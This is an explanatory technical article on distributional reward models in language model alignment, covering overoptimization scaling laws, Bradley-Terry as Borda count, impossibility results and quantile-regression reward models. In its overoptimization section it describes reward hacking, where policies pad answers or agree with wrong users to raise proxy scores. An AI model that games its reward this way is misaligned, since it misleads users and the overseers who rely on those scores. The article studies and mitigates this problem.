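# Distributional reward models and risk-averse optimization in language model alignment

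## Reward models, overoptimization and two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers train it on judgements by people or other AI systems, then use its scores to train a language model. An ordinary reward model returns a single number, while a distributional reward model returns a spread of possible scores for the same response, either as a probability distribution or as a set of quantiles (cut points that divide the distribution into stated shares). Risk-averse optimization penalizes a response when the spread is wide or its lower end is bad, even if the average is fine.

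Researchers build distributional reward models to represent disagreement among people, who often judge the same response differently. They also build them to guard against the reward model's own errors, which do more damage once a language model is trained to maximize its reward. These purposes need different kinds of spread in the reward distribution, which the literature does not always distinguish.

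### RLHF and best-of-n

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with developers collecting many thousands of human comparisons. In each comparison, a person reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one.

To get from picks to scores, the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring y to another response y′ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

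P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

A gap of 0 gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only gaps matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, and a score means little on its own.

Training then minimizes the average of −log P over the choices people made, a loss given in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty. If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the other, the loss for that comparison is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response 1 point below, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model's weights until the average loss stops falling.

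The next stage trains the language model, which the field calls the policy and treats as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training pushes the policy to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is usually the policy as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. To compute it, take the log of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and average this over responses the policy writes. The KL is zero if the policy has not moved. If the policy writes only responses from a set that the reference model produces one time in ten, and keeps their relative proportions, the KL is log 10, or about 2.3. The strength β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

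*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis from the exact solution to this objective. The best policy gives each response its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Two extra points of reward multiply a response's relative odds by about 7 when β = 1 and by about 55 when β = 0.5. The multiplier is the same whether the response deserved the two points or the reward model made a mistake. The paper proves more generally that the reward lost by training on a flawed score grows with the size of the flaw and as β shrinks.

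Developers can't compute that solution directly because there are too many possible responses. They approximate it with algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which sample responses, score them and raise the probability of those that scored well.

Best-of-n sampling needs no further training. It draws n responses from the unchanged model and returns the one with the highest reward score. It requires n generations for every answer, but it is simple, and its KL divergence follows the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for 16 samples and about 5.9 for a thousand. On a safety task and a summarization task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest reward theoretically available at a given KL, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. Best-of-n is therefore a reasonable low-compute substitute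 for training in experiments, at least over the modest KL range it can reach.

### Overoptimization

A reward model only approximates the judgements it learned from. If a policy is optimized hard enough for higher scores, the scores may eventually keep rising while the responses get worse. This is overoptimization, a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives as typical symptoms responses that grow longer without adding information and responses that agree with a user who is wrong.

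Measuring this with people is expensive, since they would have to judge new responses at every stage of optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the rest, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy's score, by best-of-n or PPO, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model as a stand-in for true quality.

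The two scores rise together at first. Then the gold score flattens and falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted separately for each method, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n
- d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve bends down more slowly, so both the improvement and the later decline take more KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

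Larger proxies did better, and b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same KL as a policy with 1.2 billion parameters.

Policies trained with the KL penalty had the same gold score, at any given KL, as policies trained without it, so its effect resembled early stopping. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds, the standard safeguard limits how far a policy moves from its starting point but does not improve the gold score it reaches at a given distance. Methods that change the reward itself, such as averaging an ensemble of reward models or penalizing uncertain scores, could still improve it.

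Random noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain why quality falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy score raises the gold score, on average, by a fraction of a point equal to the gold variance divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances. With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real, and whatever the variances, the average gold score never falls as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest that the fall most likely comes mainly from responses outside the range of the reward model's training data, though they did not test this separately. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

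The eventual decline depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the responses that optimization selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. Such a proxy ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n under it cannot do systematic harm. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call the decline a "structural guarantee" of optimizing simplified objectives.

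The 2022 experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation, and its gold model was only a model of human judgement. The problem persists in newer work. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The reward was the weighted share of written criteria that a weaker AI judge marked as satisfied. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on prompts from a separate benchmark and had both the weaker judge and a stronger one grade the answers. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

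The same recipe lowered scores by three points in one field and by more than twenty in another. The proxy was an AI judge with a checklist, and a learned reward model might behave differently. The stronger judge is not ground truth either. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in that judge could not make its score curve turn downwards, but a bias that changes with the policy could.

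More preference data improves the best achievable gold score, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the proxy-gold design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would multiply the gain by only about 1.4. For the smallest proxies, the data do not distinguish this formula from plain logarithmic growth, but they rule out growth proportional to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted finished responses rather than training a policy, so they measured the peak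 gain but not how far quality drops in a long training run.

Another option is to collect fresh judgements on the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrinks with each round, though the improvement starts to level off after three rounds and the problem never quite disappears.

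### Disagreement and ignorance

Take a joke that half the raters like and half dislike. A thousand further ratings would leave the split where it is, because the raters really do differ. This is aleatoric uncertainty: spread that more data of the same kind would not remove. (It can shrink if the reward model receives information it lacked before, such as who gave each rating. Researchers call such unrecorded influences hidden context.)

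Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, and more data would reduce it. For example, a reward model trained only on answers of a few paragraphs of prose has little basis for scoring a long dialogue in verse, even if people might agree entirely about how good it is. A few hundred judgements of similar answers would make the score much more reliable. This kind of uncertainty matters most for overoptimization, because RLHF keeps producing unfamiliar responses. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy samples from its own current distribution, which shifts with every update.

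A single score shows neither kind of uncertainty. If half the raters prefer the divisive joke and half prefer a bland one that everybody finds passable, Bradley-Terry training gives the two jokes the same score. The verse dialogue gets an arbitrary score that looks like any other. The Bradley-Terry probability doesn't distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, because 50% can mean that raters are evenly split or that the reward model has not learned which response they prefer.

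To estimate epistemic uncertainty, researchers commonly train several reward models (an ensemble) and measure how much their scores differ. To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, they can train one model to output both a mean and a variance. In practice, the two kinds get mixed up. *RewardUQ* describes mean-and-variance models as capturing aleatoric uncertainty, but some of the works it lists under that heading also appear in its list of methods that penalize uncertain rewards to prevent overoptimization. This overlap isn't always a mistake, because a few of those works also use ensembles.

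*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning in general, measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately and combines them in one adjusted score. It explicitly assumes a limit on the reward's error that depends on the uncertainty. This is plausible for epistemic uncertainty if it is estimated well, but the link is looser for disagreement. Although split votes make the average opinion harder to learn from a small sample, with enough ratings a reward model can learn that average exactly, even for a joke that divides people.

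A penalty based on the wrong spread therefore marks down the joke, whose score contains no error. It may also fail to penalize the verse dialogue, because a model that has only learned where raters disagree won't necessarily predict a wide spread for something it has never seen. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) state in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a variance penalty helps against reward errors only if the variance tracks epistemic uncertainty. Conversely, five reward models trained on the same divided ratings may all give the joke the same middling score, and their agreement would hide the disagreement among people.

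### Three ways to weigh the bad end

Suppose a response has ten equally likely scores: 1, 2, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 7. The mean is 5. A second response always scores 5. An optimizer that uses only the mean ranks the two equally, while a risk-averse one ranks the second higher.

A lower quantile is the score below which a given small share of the distribution lies. In a list this short, the 20% quantile is the second-lowest score, 2. The quantile doesn't depend on how low the scores below it are. If the lowest score were −9 instead of 1, the quantile would still be 2.

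Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, where the worst are a chosen percentage of the total. If the two lowest of ten scores are 1 and 2, CVaR at 20% is 1.5. Replacing the 1 with −9 would lower it to −3.5.

Entropic risk takes every score into account but gives low ones much more weight. The formula is −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where E is the average over the possible scores r. For the ten scores above, β = 1 gives 2.94. The result approaches the mean as β grows (4.82 at β = 10) and the worst score as β shrinks (1.23 at β = 0.1). For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the KL penalty, but they note that the two need not be equal.

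The calculation is the same whether the ten numbers come from raters or reward models, but the result means something different in each case. With ten raters, a CVaR of 1.5 is the average score from the two people who liked the response least, whereas with ten reward models it is a cautious estimate of a single true score.

The idea of learning a whole distribution came from reinforcement learning. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos proposed it in 2017 for returns, the total reward an agent collects over time. Hahami and colleagues point out that in RLHF the uncertain quantity is the reward itself, since nothing random happens between the policy's choice of words and the finished text.

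## What theory says a single score does with disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how disagreement among judges affects an ordinary reward model's score with unlimited training data. They proved that Bradley-Terry training acts as a voting rule, which can rank responses differently than ranking them by average benefit to the people concerned.

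### One formula for several kinds of disagreement

The usual theory gives each response a utility u(a), a number for how good response a is. Siththaranjan and colleagues write u(a, z) instead, where z is the hidden context: anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Each comparison has its own z, which varies at random from one comparison to the next. It can stand for quite different things:

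- the person judging, when a dataset pools anonymous labels from many annotators;
- the criterion, as in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where one part compares responses by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness;
- a fact that the judge knows and the reward model doesn't, such as the date;
- momentary error, if z adds a random slip to the judge's opinion of each response.

Given z, the judge picks the response with the higher utility, or picks at random if the two are equal. The probability p(a, b) that a beats b is the share of contexts in which a has the higher utility, plus half the share in which they tie. A reward model can learn only these probabilities from the comparisons, however many there are.

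An obvious way to reduce u(a, z) to one number is expected utility, the average of u(a, z) over all contexts. A model trained by least squares on numerical utilities would learn this average, but one trained on comparisons generally learns something else.

### Borda count

The Borda count of a response is the probability that it beats a response picked at random from the candidates, with a comparison against itself counting as half a win. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the equivalent election rule in the 18th century, in which each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training scores response a above response b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

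Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training ends when no change to any single score would lower the loss. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) to zero gives

average over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)])) = average over b of p(a, b)

The right side is the Borda count of a. The left side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts for a, and it is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response. A response with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher score. Training makes the predicted and actual win rates match on average for each response, but they can still differ for particular pairs.

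Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF and hidden context.

The theorem describes an ideal case in which training compares every pair of responses equally often and can give each response any score. A real reward model is a neural network trained on few comparisons per prompt, and it has to generalize between prompts, so it can only approximate the Borda order.

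Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order and the expected-utility order are the same when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, given a mild condition on the noise that normal and uniform distributions both meet. This is because, of two equally noisy responses, the one with the higher average utility is more likely to beat any third response. Lapses of attention might come close to this kind of noise, but real disagreement usually doesn't, because some responses divide people much more than others.

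### A case where the order reverses

The paper's example has three responses whose utilities depend on z, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A is worth 10 when z is at most 0.6 and 0 otherwise. B is worth 3 when z is at most 0.9 and 1 otherwise. C is always worth 2.

| Response | Expected utility | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
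| B | 2.8 | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

The Borda count of A is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3, or 0.57, and that of B is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3, or 0.60. Bradley-Terry training therefore ranks B first, although A has more than twice B's expected utility. This happens even though most judgements in each of the three pairs favour the response with the higher expected utility. B ranks first because it beats C in 90% of judgements, while A beats C in only 60%.

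Solving the equation above for this case gives scores of about 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that A beats B 46% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. No set of scores could fit all three pairs. A Bradley-Terry model that matches the odds of 1.5 to 1 for A over B and 9 to 1 for B over C must give odds of 13.5 to 1 for A over C, but the actual odds are 1.5 to 1.

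*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when the data don't fit a Bradley-Terry model, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the real ones in KL divergence. The divergence is averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data, so the choice of pairs affects the scores.

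The mix of responses being compared can even decide the winner. In the three-response example, B leads A only if C makes up more than a quarter of the responses they are compared against. Adding enough paraphrases of A or B would put A back in the lead, even though no one's preferences had changed. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious weakness for language models, which tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer. The number of copies depends on how developers sampled responses and has little to do with what people want.

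The error also grows in the next stage of training. B scores only about 0.15 points higher than A, but with β = 0.1, the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective multiplies the odds of B relative to A by more than four.

Some developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win. In this example, that would restore the order A, B, C. Majority voting would not help where most people prefer the response with the lower expected utility.

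### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate that problem with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but low-income students may not find out how they could afford college.

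Suppose that 80% of students have high incomes and lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. The expected utility of including the information is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so it is worth including, but the response that includes it loses 80% of comparisons. Raising the benefit to low-income students from 10 points to 1,000 would not change any labels, because each label records only which response a student preferred.

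### Arguments for and against Borda count

Another result in the same paper shows that Borda count, unlike expected utility, limits how much a strong preference can affect a response's score. In each context, a response's percentile is the share of all candidate responses that it beats, counting ties as half. Its Borda count is the average of these percentiles across contexts. Someone who loves a response can raise its percentile to 1 at most, and someone who finds it disastrous can lower it to 0 at most.

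Whether the limits are good depends on whose preferences are extreme. They hurt the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and Borda count makes such catering harder. Halpern and colleagues add that Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over ones with narrower, more intense support, though critics reply that this rewards blandness.

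An ordinary reward model can heavily disfavour divisive responses even before anybody adds a penalty for disagreement. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the alternatives were the numbers from 0 to 1. Each alternative below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number. Each alternative from 0.8 upwards had a utility of twice its number in half the contexts and zero in the other half, so its expected utility was still its number. The learned scores closely followed Borda count. The top alternative, with an expected utility of 1, has a Borda count of 0.55, the same as an alternative with a utility of 0.45 in every context.

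Borda count doesn't always favour the compromise, though. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) has an example with three strategies and three queries, where the hidden context is the query. Strategy A comes first on two queries and last on the third. Strategy C comes second on all three. A wins the Borda count 4 points to 3, but C can have higher total utility if it is nearly as good as A on the first two queries and far better on the third.

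Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. A response earns one point each time an annotator ranks it above another response, so B wins with 7 points to 6 for A and 2 for C. If the first three annotators pretend to prefer C to B, their favourite, A, wins with 6 points to 5 for C and 4 for B.

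*Distributional Preference Learning* takes this incentive from voting theory and reports no case of annotators acting on it. To do so in a dataset with thousands of annotators, they would need to coordinate and have some idea of what the others prefer, which a large organized group could manage more easily than an individual. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that contributors may also influence the result by choosing which comparisons to supply. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes one proposed defence, Median-of-MLEs, which is approximately strategyproof, meaning that annotators gain little or nothing by lying.

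### Why no method can always recover expected utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of fitting the scores can solve the problem in general, so replacing Borda count would not be enough. Their proof uses only two responses and two equally common contexts.

Response a is always worth 0, while the value of response b depends on which of two equally likely contexts applies. In one possible world, b is worth 3 in the first context and −1 in the second, so its expected utility is 1 and it should rank above a. In another, b is worth 1 in the first context and −3 in the second, so its expected utility is −1 and it should rank below a. In both worlds, b wins exactly half of its comparisons with a. An algorithm given only comparisons therefore receives the same data in both worlds and must return the same ranking, which is wrong in at least one of them no matter how many comparisons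 it gets.

This proof assumes that judges always pick the response they prefer, however slight the preference. If judges are less consistent when they care less, then how often they choose one response over another gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) analysed this more favourable case in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They gave each user a personal Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by a sharpness s. The larger s is, the more reliably users choose what they prefer.

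Gölz and colleagues measured the damage by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves. With one comparison per user, every method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

on some population. This is 1.08 at s = 1 and about 2.5 at s = 5, so in the second case even the best method may achieve only 40% of the possible average utility. For RLHF, the worst case is at least roughly s when the policy can move freely. When it has to stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model, the worst case can grow exponentially with s. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted alternative would beat on average in direct comparisons, comes as close to the lower bound as any method can.

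These results are for the least favourable populations, and the exponential one now looks less alarming. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, studies RLHF with clipped rewards and focuses on whether the responses in the comparison data come from the same distribution as the outputs of the model before RLHF. It finds that RLHF can come close to the best possible average usefulness if the distributions match. If they don't, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the reply is more a refinement than a dispute. It suggests that developers should collect comparisons on the model's own outputs, which is also sensible for avoiding overoptimization.

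A policy can do well on average and still serve a minority badly, as in the Pell Grant example. One remedy is to give the system some of the hidden context, such as which groups a user belongs to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proposes a method for systems that have this information and can answer different groups differently. The method guarantees every group, even where groups overlap, the distortion bound that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the policy is free to choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss.

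The test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The test was small, and the method requires knowing each person's group both in training and in use. For example, a college chatbot that grouped students by income would have to know or infer each student's income.

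### A distribution needs assumptions too

When the context is unavailable, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of utilities for each response, which at least makes disagreement visible. The impossibility result still applies. In the two-response proof, the utilities of b are 3 and −1 in one world and 1 and −3 in the other. Both worlds produce identical comparison data, so a distributional reward model trained on that data has to return the same distribution in both.

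More generally, if judges always pick what they prefer, changing a judge's utilities without changing their order leaves every choice the same. The scale and shape of a learned distribution therefore come partly from assumptions, for example that scores follow a normal distribution. The models in the 2023 paper also treat the scores of two responses as independent draws, although the same person judges both. Suppose some judges are generous and others harsh, but all of them score b one point above a. Then b wins every comparison, and the labels don't show how widely the scores vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when their estimates are accurate.

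It can be hard to tell whether annotators disagree at all. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers anonymous comparisons that split evenly between two responses. Half the annotators may firmly prefer one response and half the other. Every annotator may instead be inconsistent, choosing either response with equal probability. Or all of them may consider the two equal or impossible to compare, and pick at random because the form requires an answer. The labels look the same in each case, but developers should respond differently, because personalized answers make sense only if annotators actually prefer different responses.

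Researchers can tell these cases apart by collecting better data. If annotators see the same pair twice, and their two answers are independent given their lasting views, a firm split makes them agree with themselves more often than with each other. An option to abstain shows how many have no preference. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably identify the right response to disagreement only when they had both kinds of data, and they have not tested this on real annotators. Repeated answers and abstentions also don't measure what is at stake for each person, so they wouldn't show how much a low-income student needs to hear about the grant.

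## How a reward model is trained to output a distribution

To build an ordinary reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score. A distributional reward model has several outputs that together describe a distribution. Developers can train one in many ways, and the loss and training data determine what the spread of the distribution measures.

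### Mean and variance

The simplest version has two outputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to produce a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and treated the response's utility as normally distributed. (To keep σ positive, they computed it as log(1 + exp(f)), where f is the second output.) When a judge prefers response a to response b, the loss is

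−log Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The Φ term is the probability that a draw from a's distribution exceeds an independent draw from b's.

Suppose a's mean is 1 point higher than b's. The model predicts that a wins 92% of comparisons if both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% if both are 2. If the judge picks a, the loss is 0.08 with the narrow distributions and 0.45 with the wide ones. If the judge picks b, the loss is 2.54 with the narrow distributions and 1.02 with the wide ones. Narrow distributions give a lower loss when the labels are predictable and a much higher loss when they aren't, so training widens the distributions of responses that the judge sometimes prefers and sometimes rejects in similar comparisons.

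Comparisons with other responses can show which of two responses is the divisive one, which a single comparison between the two can't. The divisive response's win rate depends much less on how good the rival is. For example, if a steady response has σ = 0.5 and a divisive one has σ = 2, both with a mean of 1, then against a rival with a mean of 0 and σ = 0.5, the steady response wins 92% of the time and the divisive one 69%. Against a rival with a mean of 2 and σ = 0.5, the steady response wins 8% of the time and the divisive one 31%.

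Real datasets rarely compare one response with many others, so the model has to estimate σ from the results of comparisons between similar responses. σ therefore also reflects what the network fails to learn. If the network can't distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones, it can't predict the labels on proofs, and training will increase σ for proofs even if every judge agrees about them.

Multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same constant doesn't change the predictions. For example, means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 5 also give 92%. The loss therefore determines only the ratios between these numbers, and their absolute size depends on incidental factors such as the starting weights and the length of training. Some uses are unaffected by scale, such as ranking responses by μ − 2σ. But if the means and standard deviations all grow tenfold, a penalty proportional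 to the variance grows a hundredfold, so its strength relative to the means is arbitrary unless developers fix the scale some other way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize the spread with a measure that avoids this problem. They call it r², by analogy with regression:

r² = variance of the means across responses / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

An r² of 1 means that hidden context plays no part. r² was 0.89 for a mean-and-variance model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, and 0.53 for one trained on helpfulness and harmlessness labels together, with no indication of which was which.

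The formula inside the loss is the model of comparisons that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) presents it alongside the Bradley-Terry model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry from a general probabilistic reward model by assuming that the difference between two rewards follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1. On this reading, an ordinary reward model already assumes a spread, but it is the same for every pair of responses (a standard deviation of about 1.8 for the difference). The mean-and-variance model lets the spread vary from pair to pair.

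### Probabilities on fixed values

A normal distribution has one peak, so it describes a response that people either love or hate rather badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues' other version, the categorical model, can have several peaks. It has ten outputs, which the model converts into probabilities that the response is worth 0, 1/9, 2/9 and so on up to 1. Writing p(i | a) for the probability that response a has the i-th value, the loss when a judge prefers a to b is

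−log [ sum over i > j of p(i | a) × p(j | b) + ½ × sum over i of p(i | a) × p(i | b) ]

This loss is again the negative log of the probability that a reward drawn for response a exceeds one drawn for response b, with ties counting as half. A response with half its probability on 0 and half on 1 would win 75% of comparisons against a response certain to be worth 0, and 25% against one certain to be worth 1. A response certain to be worth 5/9 would win 100% of comparisons against the response worth 0 and none against the response worth 1.

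The researchers found that training was more stable with an entropy bonus, which subtracts 0.1 times the average entropy of the predicted distributions from the loss. Entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one value and about 2.3 when it is spread evenly over ten, so the bonus can lower the loss by up to 0.23, compared with a loss of 0.69 for a model that predicts 50% for a pair. The bonus makes every distribution somewhat wider than the comparisons alone would, and this extra width does not come from disagreement.

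Fixing the ten values between 0 and 1 sets the scale only by convention, because the loss depends only on which of two values is higher, not on how far apart they are. Replacing them with 0, 1, 10, 100 and so on would leave every predicted win rate unchanged. The ranking of responses by a lower quantile would also stay the same, because a quantile depends only on the order of the values, but the ranking by mean or CVaR might change.

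On the same two sets of HH-RLHF labels, the categorical models had an r² of 0.63 for helpfulness alone and 0.41 for the combined labels, compared with 0.89 and 0.53 for the mean-and-variance models. The r² of both kinds of model fell with the added hidden context, but their estimates of how much of the variation it explained differed considerably. The entropy bonus may account for part of this difference. r² is better suited to comparing datasets under one model construction than to measuring disagreement in absolute terms.

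In their simulation with the numbers from 0 to 1, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned distributions were wide for the divisive alternatives, as they should be. They stress that this spread comes from hidden context and would remain even with unlimited data.

### Quantile regression

In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained a reward model on absolute scores instead of comparisons. Many newer datasets rate each response separately for qualities such as helpfulness or truthfulness. These ratings also show how much better one response is than another.

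Ordinary regression minimizes the squared error and so estimates the mean. Quantile regression uses an asymmetric loss, often called the pinball loss. For a label y, an estimate q and a quantile level τ between 0 and 1, the loss is

- τ × (y − q) if the label is above the estimate
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the label is below it

For the 5% quantile, a label one point below the estimate adds 0.95 to the loss, while a label one point above adds only 0.05. Minimizing the loss therefore lowers the estimate until few labels fall below it. In general, raising the estimate slightly increases the loss by 1 − τ per unit for each label below it and reduces the loss by τ per unit for each label above it. These two effects balance when a share τ of the labels lies below the estimate, which is the definition of the τ quantile.

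Dorka's model builds on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model. This backbone stays frozen, so Dorka could compute each response's features once and reuse them. Training has two stages.

In the first stage, Dorka fits a separate linear regression from the features to each of 19 quantiles (5%, 10% and so on up to 95%) for each of 19 attributes, or 361 regressions in all. The attributes come from eight datasets and include correctness, honesty, safety and code readability. Dorka rescales every label to between 0 and 1 and uses at most 60,000 examples per attribute. Because the regressions are separate, the 10% estimate for a response can fall below its 5% estimate.

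The second stage trains a gating network, a small neural network that reads features of the prompt alone and produces a weight for each attribute. The weights g are positive and sum to 1. They combine the attributes' quantiles Q into one distribution of rewards:

combined Q(τ) = sum over attributes m of g(m) × Q(m, τ)

The mean of this distribution is the reward in a standard Bradley-Terry loss on ten datasets of comparisons. This stage trains only the gating network.

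### What happens to conflict between attributes

Dorka's equation averages quantiles, which is different from mixing distributions. But Dorka describes the result in a diagram as a mixture of the attributes' distributions, and says the model can represent conflicting preferences as separate peaks.

Suppose a response's helpfulness distribution is concentrated at 0.9, its safety distribution is concentrated at 0.1, and the gating network weights the two equally. Every quantile of helpfulness is 0.9 and every quantile of safety is 0.1, so every quantile of the combination is 0.5. The combined distribution has a single peak at 0.5, where neither original distribution has any probability. A mixture of the two would put half the probability at 0.9 and half at 0.1. Dorka doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from the equation.

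The difference matters for risk aversion. Dorka's risk-averse objective is the expected value of −exp(−λr), where r is the reward and a larger λ gives more weight to low rewards. (Dorka uses lower quantiles only to evaluate the trained policy, although Hahami and colleagues describe the method as optimizing them.) Dorka gives no value for λ, but with λ = 5 as an illustration, the averaged distribution has a utility of about −0.08 and the mixture about −0.31, the same as a guaranteed reward of about 0.23. Averaging never gives a lower utility than mixing, because the utility function is concave. The model therefore understates the risk that the objective is supposed to penalize whenever attributes conflict.

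The averaged quantiles are the quantiles of a weighted average of the attribute scores if the attributes rise and fall together, so that whatever makes the helpfulness score low also makes the safety score low. This could suit a single judgement that everyone forms by weighing the same attributes in the same way, but not a population in which some people care about helpfulness and others about safety.

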